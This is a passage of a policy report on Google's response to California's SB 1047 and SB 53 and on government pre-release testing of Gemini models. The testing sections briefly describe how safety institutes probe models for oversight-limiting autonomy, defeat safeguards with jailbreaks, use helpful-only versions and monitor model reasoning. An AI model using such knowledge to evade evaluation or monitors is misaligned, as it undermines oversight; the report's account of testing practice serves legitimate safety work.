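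The Assembly committee's analysis shows that this did not settle the matter. OpenAI had said that its models change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had been trained on 13 trillion tokens. Someone could therefore alter a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to transfer responsibility, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of alterations. Its remedy was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027. The later switch to a duty of reasonable care also helped, because it did not require developers to foresee every alteration.

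The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill, calling its requirements impractical and perhaps technically infeasible. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice argued that the harms were "theoretical" and that companies could not be sure which models were in scope. The objection about scope is weak in Google's case, because a company that spends $100 million on computing will know roughly how much it has used. The lack of past catastrophes is poor evidence about models more powerful than any that yet existed, and Google DeepMind had itself just published danger levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

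Stoica offered a more careful version of the argument from uncertainty. He wanted the state to fund research into reliable tests first. He expected public and commercial pressure to make companies use those tests, and would consider a legal mandate only if that pressure failed. Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked whether that meant waiting for a catastrophe. Wiener pointed out that a huge number of people had died by the time cars were regulated in the 1960s.

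Chamber of Progress (2024), another industry group, objected that the bill would entrench the largest developers and disadvantage newcomers. If so, Google would have benefited. The Assembly committee thought the burden on any developer was small. It considered basic risk assessments the least that Californians should expect, and thought the cost threshold exempted ordinary start-ups.

### Had Google already promised to do this?

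Wiener usually replied that the bill asked companies to do what they already said they did. At the July hearing he told the committee that all the large laboratories had committed to safety evaluations, first at the White House and again in South Korea. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, said it simply turned the industry's own best practice into law. The bill's requirements only partly matched the commitments Google had signed in Seoul six weeks before the hearing.

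| | Seoul commitments | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Yes | Yes, with records that let others repeat them |
| Unacceptable danger | Company sets its own thresholds | Law defines critical harm and bans release at "unreasonable risk" |
| Safety policy | Company publishes a framework | Company publishes a protocol and must follow it |
| Outside checks | Company explains how outsiders take part, if they do | Yearly independent audit from 2026 |
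| Incidents | No reporting deadline | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection from retaliation |
| Enforcement | None | Lawsuits by the Attorney General |

Wiener was right that the Seoul commitments already covered testing and written safety policies, but SB 1047 added audits, incident reports, whistleblower protections and the prospect of a lawsuit. Google could therefore sign the commitments and oppose the bill without contradicting itself, though signing made it harder for the company to argue that the tests were impossible.

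Google's Seoul pledge went further than SB 1047 in one respect. Google had promised not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, while the bill required reasonable care during development but banned only the use and release of such a model.

Google complained that SB 1047 was vague, though the Seoul commitments it signed are also hedged. Google interprets those commitments itself, whereas a judge would have interpreted the bill's "reasonable care" standard. A company has good reason to want a law to be more precise than its own promise. But the bill's flexible wording was partly a concession to industry, and a more exact law would have given developers less freedom to choose their own methods. Wiener told the hearing that he was open to better wording for the testing requirement.

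### Amendments, votes and veto

The Assembly amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The new version dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed companies' certifications and accredited auditors. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and the certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement, and it added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. However, outside audits would now start in 2026 instead of 2028, a change since June that did not favour the companies.

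Anthropic had requested several of these changes. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the company wrote to the legislature on 23 July, signalling that it could support an amended bill. Anthropic wanted the state to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold them liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, and the final text still allowed some through court orders. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain.

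None of this satisfied the other large developers. OpenAI opposed the bill. Meta, which had formally registered only "Concerns", declined to discuss the amendments, and its California policy lead had already called the bill very hard to fix. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on 23 August that no amount of clarification could repair the bill. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, was the exception and urged California to pass it.

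The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including some from Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign it, according to the same entry. They thought companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before, also signed, and had earlier called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement released by Senator Wiener's office. The letter shows that opinion inside Google's laboratory was divided, but not how many people there supported the bill, because the 113 signatories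 were current and former employees of five companies.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The California Chamber of Commerce had made much the same argument in June, complaining that the bill regulated the technology instead of its risky applications. Regulating by application is difficult because a general-purpose model has no single application, and someone planning an attack will not declare a high-risk use. Newsom did accept Wiener's main premise that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

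After the veto, Google thanked the governor in a statement to The Verge, which suggests that the August amendments had not ended the company's opposition. The veto left testing before release voluntary, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that October.

### Google and binding rules since the veto

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. His office again presented the bill as a way of writing voluntary commitments into law, and named Google among the companies that had made them. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown duty, yearly audits and ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, and it met less resistance. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) shows that no senator voted against it in committee that spring. Anthropic supported the bill, and after it passed the legislature, Meta called it a step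 in the right direction. OpenAI opposed it.

In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed TechNet, one of Google's trade groups, as opposed unless the bill was amended, but noted that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. In New York, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Tech:NYC, which both represent Google, opposed the RAISE Act, another state bill on frontier model safety.

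Google preferred federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. *AI companies' policy advocacy* reports that Google wanted this together with a light federal framework, and that in August 2025 it also supported a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed pre-emption. A federal framework would replace the states' rules with national ones, while a moratorium alone would remove them with no substitute.

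Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has since gone further. In September 2026 he backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, as Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. His support does not commit Google to any particular law, but a slowdown would be hard to sustain through voluntary promises because companies that kept them could fall behind those that did not.

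## Google's models and the government testing institutes

Google's oldest voluntary agreement on outside testing of its unreleased models was with Britain. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Downing Street, and all three agreed to let British officials test their companies' latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the following month that the companies would give "early or priority access", but his staff were still working out what that meant.

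Officials first asked for the model weights. The companies refused, because handing their most valuable property to one government would invite the same request from others. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. They still worried that a company might watch the tests on its own servers and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies therefore agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers who they were. The testers would not type in classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed advice on the first can do the same for the second.

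### The Bletchley agreement

Britain then sought wider support at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023 ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the agreement, lists Google and Google DeepMind separately among the companies. Participants accepted that models need testing before and after deployment, and that developers and governments share responsibility for it. Governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries.

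The Bletchley statement was not binding. It did not require companies to hand over models, set a date for doing so, or specify what would happen if a test found something dangerous. Ministers described it in stronger terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called it a "historic agreement", and the government told the UK Parliament that it welcomed companies' commitments to allow testing before deployment. The companies may have given such commitments in private, as they had in Downing Street, but the statement does not contain them.

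Britain had a better claim on Google under this text than it later had under the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Gemini is developed at least partly in Britain, but under the Seoul text only the United States counts as Google's home government.

### How an institute tests a model

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of work, describes four areas of testing. Staff examine whether a model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and how it might affect individuals and society, for instance by manipulating people's beliefs. They also test whether it can complete long tasks on its own in ways that limit human oversight, and they try to break its safeguards.

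A test begins with automated questions and tasks. Other AI models grade the answers using expert-written marking schemes. In one common exercise, the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. If the results are worrying, specialists question the model by hand and look for better ways of drawing out its abilities. In the most serious cases, researchers may also compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The automated round takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. Tests in the second round take another week or two, and those in the third can take several weeks. The institute described this sequence as an ideal it was working towards. To save time, staff write the test plan and a draft report before the model arrives.

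The institute also wants a "helpful-only" version of the model, one the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Switching off the filters around an ordinary model works less well, because the model itself may still refuse. A tester could then mistake a refusal for an inability, and an attacker might later find a way around the refusal. The institute also asks for permission to fine-tune the model and for regular talks with the company's own testers.

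A good result does not certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out every risk. The institute has mostly shared its results with the companies and the rest of government, as the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges. For security and intellectual property reasons, it often does not tell the public what it found or whether a company acted on the findings. It also needs the companies' goodwill. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," said Irving, who thought this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

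### What is known about Google in 2024

The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* relayed a Financial Times report that the UK institute had access to Gemini Ultra, Google's most capable model at the start of 2024, before its release. This is the best evidence of Google's cooperation that year. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were meanwhile pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The institute could not block a release, so the second question had no firm answer.

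Almost a year later, three anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before release. Two of them said the institute had found no significant new risks. Their accounts are fairly good evidence that the test took place, but little evidence of how thorough it was. The test became known through these sources, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the institute's tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the documents they published at launch.

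The institute's own publications do not establish whether it tested Gemini. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, summarised tests of several publicly available models without naming them. Some could provide knowledge with harmful uses, and even basic jailbreaks defeated their safeguards. The institute also mentioned testing one frontier model before its deployment, a test the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. The timing fits Gemini Ultra, but the institute did not identify the model.

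Even less is known about Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". Fortune (2025) reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini. Neither account specifies which versions the institute received or whether it received them before their public release.

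### The American institute

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with two of Google's closest rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, that gave the institute access to their models before release. Google was not included and had announced no similar agreement. The reason is unclear, and its absence doesn't show that it refused. The Frontier Model Forum had joined the institute's consortium that February, but joining was not an agreement to submit models for testing.

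Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements about twenty months later, on 5 May 2026. By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities.

CAISI may now evaluate Google's models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and its staff can test them in classified settings, so they don't have to use harmless stand-ins as the British testers did. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when NIST announced the agreements, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many involved Gemini, and it did not say that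 Google must submit every new model.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", and published no safety report with it. Within days it made the model available to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, when the model was ready for full release. Six days later, Fortune reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model.

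The model card appeared on 16 April. It was eight pages long, with a short section on safety and no mention of outside testing, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that the delay and the missing results suggested Google had not finished its tests before release. He said Google might instead have finished them but now be withholding results until a model reached all its users. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing its evaluations, which found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

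On 29 August PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments and asked it to set a timetable for future safety reports and to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. "AI safety commitments without transparency are meaningless," wrote Shami Chakrabarti, another signatory, in a statement published with PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025).

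Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks by UK AISI and others as part of their development, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also named three of the outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had given the model to UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. UK AISI's testing therefore could not have informed the decision to release the model, and it was part of development only if development includes the weeks after the public began using it.

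### Did Google break its Seoul commitments?

Google's delay is harder to reconcile with what Hassabis had agreed to in Downing Street than with the Seoul commitments, which did not entitle the British institute to early access.

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of commitment I, which requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The charge is weak because Google said it had done its own tests in time, nobody has shown otherwise, and companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" under the commitment.

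The complaint about late publication is stronger. The Seoul promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limits has no deadline, so Google can say that it did report. But its excuse for the delay, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, was poor. The Seoul text has no exception for experimental models, and the label meant little once anyone could use the model for free.

Google's conduct is hardest to defend under commitment VIII, under which a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. The words "if at all" made this promise easy to keep, because Google could have complied by stating that no government had tested the model before release. But Google didn't answer the question for five months, even after journalists had asked it directly, and did so only when the lawmakers' letter was about to appear. Google has a technical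 defence because the commitment set no deadline, but it did not give the explanation when it would have been useful.

The other outside testers may not have seen the model before the public did either. Google told the Future of Life Institute that one outside group had three to five weeks of continuous access before deployment. But the most extensive access Google gave anyone was to a preview labelled 05-06, for 6 May, which was six weeks after the first public release. "Before deployment" therefore seems to have meant before the finished version was released, at least for that preview, though some groups could have had more limited access earlier.

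The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also shows how this access compared with OpenAI's. Google's testers could switch off the safety filters but did not receive a helpful-only model. OpenAI provided one for GPT-5, and named both the British and American institutes among its testers. Google paid its outside testers and let them choose their methods, but its own staff rated the severity of the testers' findings and wrote the reports.

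### Gemini 3 and the agreements of December 2025

Google disclosed far more about outside testing when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The launch announcement, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, said that Google had provided early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. It did not specify how early the institute got the model, which version it had or what it found. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether other companies had given the institute similar access, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

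Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives some results from outside testing, but attributes them only to "specialist independent groups". In chemistry and biology, these groups found that the model might save trained users time but was of little use to less trained ones, and sometimes hindered them. They rated its potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear weapons as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels. Google considered both findings consistent with its own.

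The outside groups had tested a similar, earlier version of the model, and Google judged that the final version was not materially more capable. This is a reasonable way to gain time. The British institute was considering doing most of its testing on such versions, though it regarded how similar they must be as an unsolved question. For Gemini 3 Pro, the public has to rely on Google's own judgment that the two versions were similar.

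On 11 December 2025 Google DeepMind and the British government announced a wider partnership that combined joint research with access to models. The research covers how to monitor the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and how a model can harm people's wellbeing even while it follows instructions correctly. It also includes simulating work tasks to predict AI's effects on the labour market. Isaac and Larter promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas for the work. Researchers can do much of this research with models already on the market, so a joint paper is not evidence that the institute tested a model before release.

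The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It does not define "priority" or mention access before release, so it is hardly more precise than Sunak's 2023 announcement. It also covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments, which would make the British state a customer of the company whose models it tests. The two sides agreed that the partnership would give Google no advantage in winning contracts.

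The European Union's code of practice, which Google has signed, sets firmer rules for outside testing. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must also give the evaluators enough access, information and time. The evaluators need not come from a government, so the code does not guarantee that the British institute will test Google's models.

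### Access in 2026 and Gemini 4

By May 2026 the British institute had about 100 staff and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist. Google had, by its own account, done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the newspaper's description of the Mythos release as a first for a major model. Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

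Those reports were about Google's rivals, but Google's promise to Britain is no more enforceable than theirs. Google now also has an agreement with CAISI.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has separate sections on independent external testing and on work with other third parties. Google had first released the model only to a restricted group, which makes it harder to say what counts as testing before release. CAISI's agreement covers evaluation before a model is "publicly available", so a test could qualify even if selected customers were already using the model. The British memorandum does not tie access to any stage of release.
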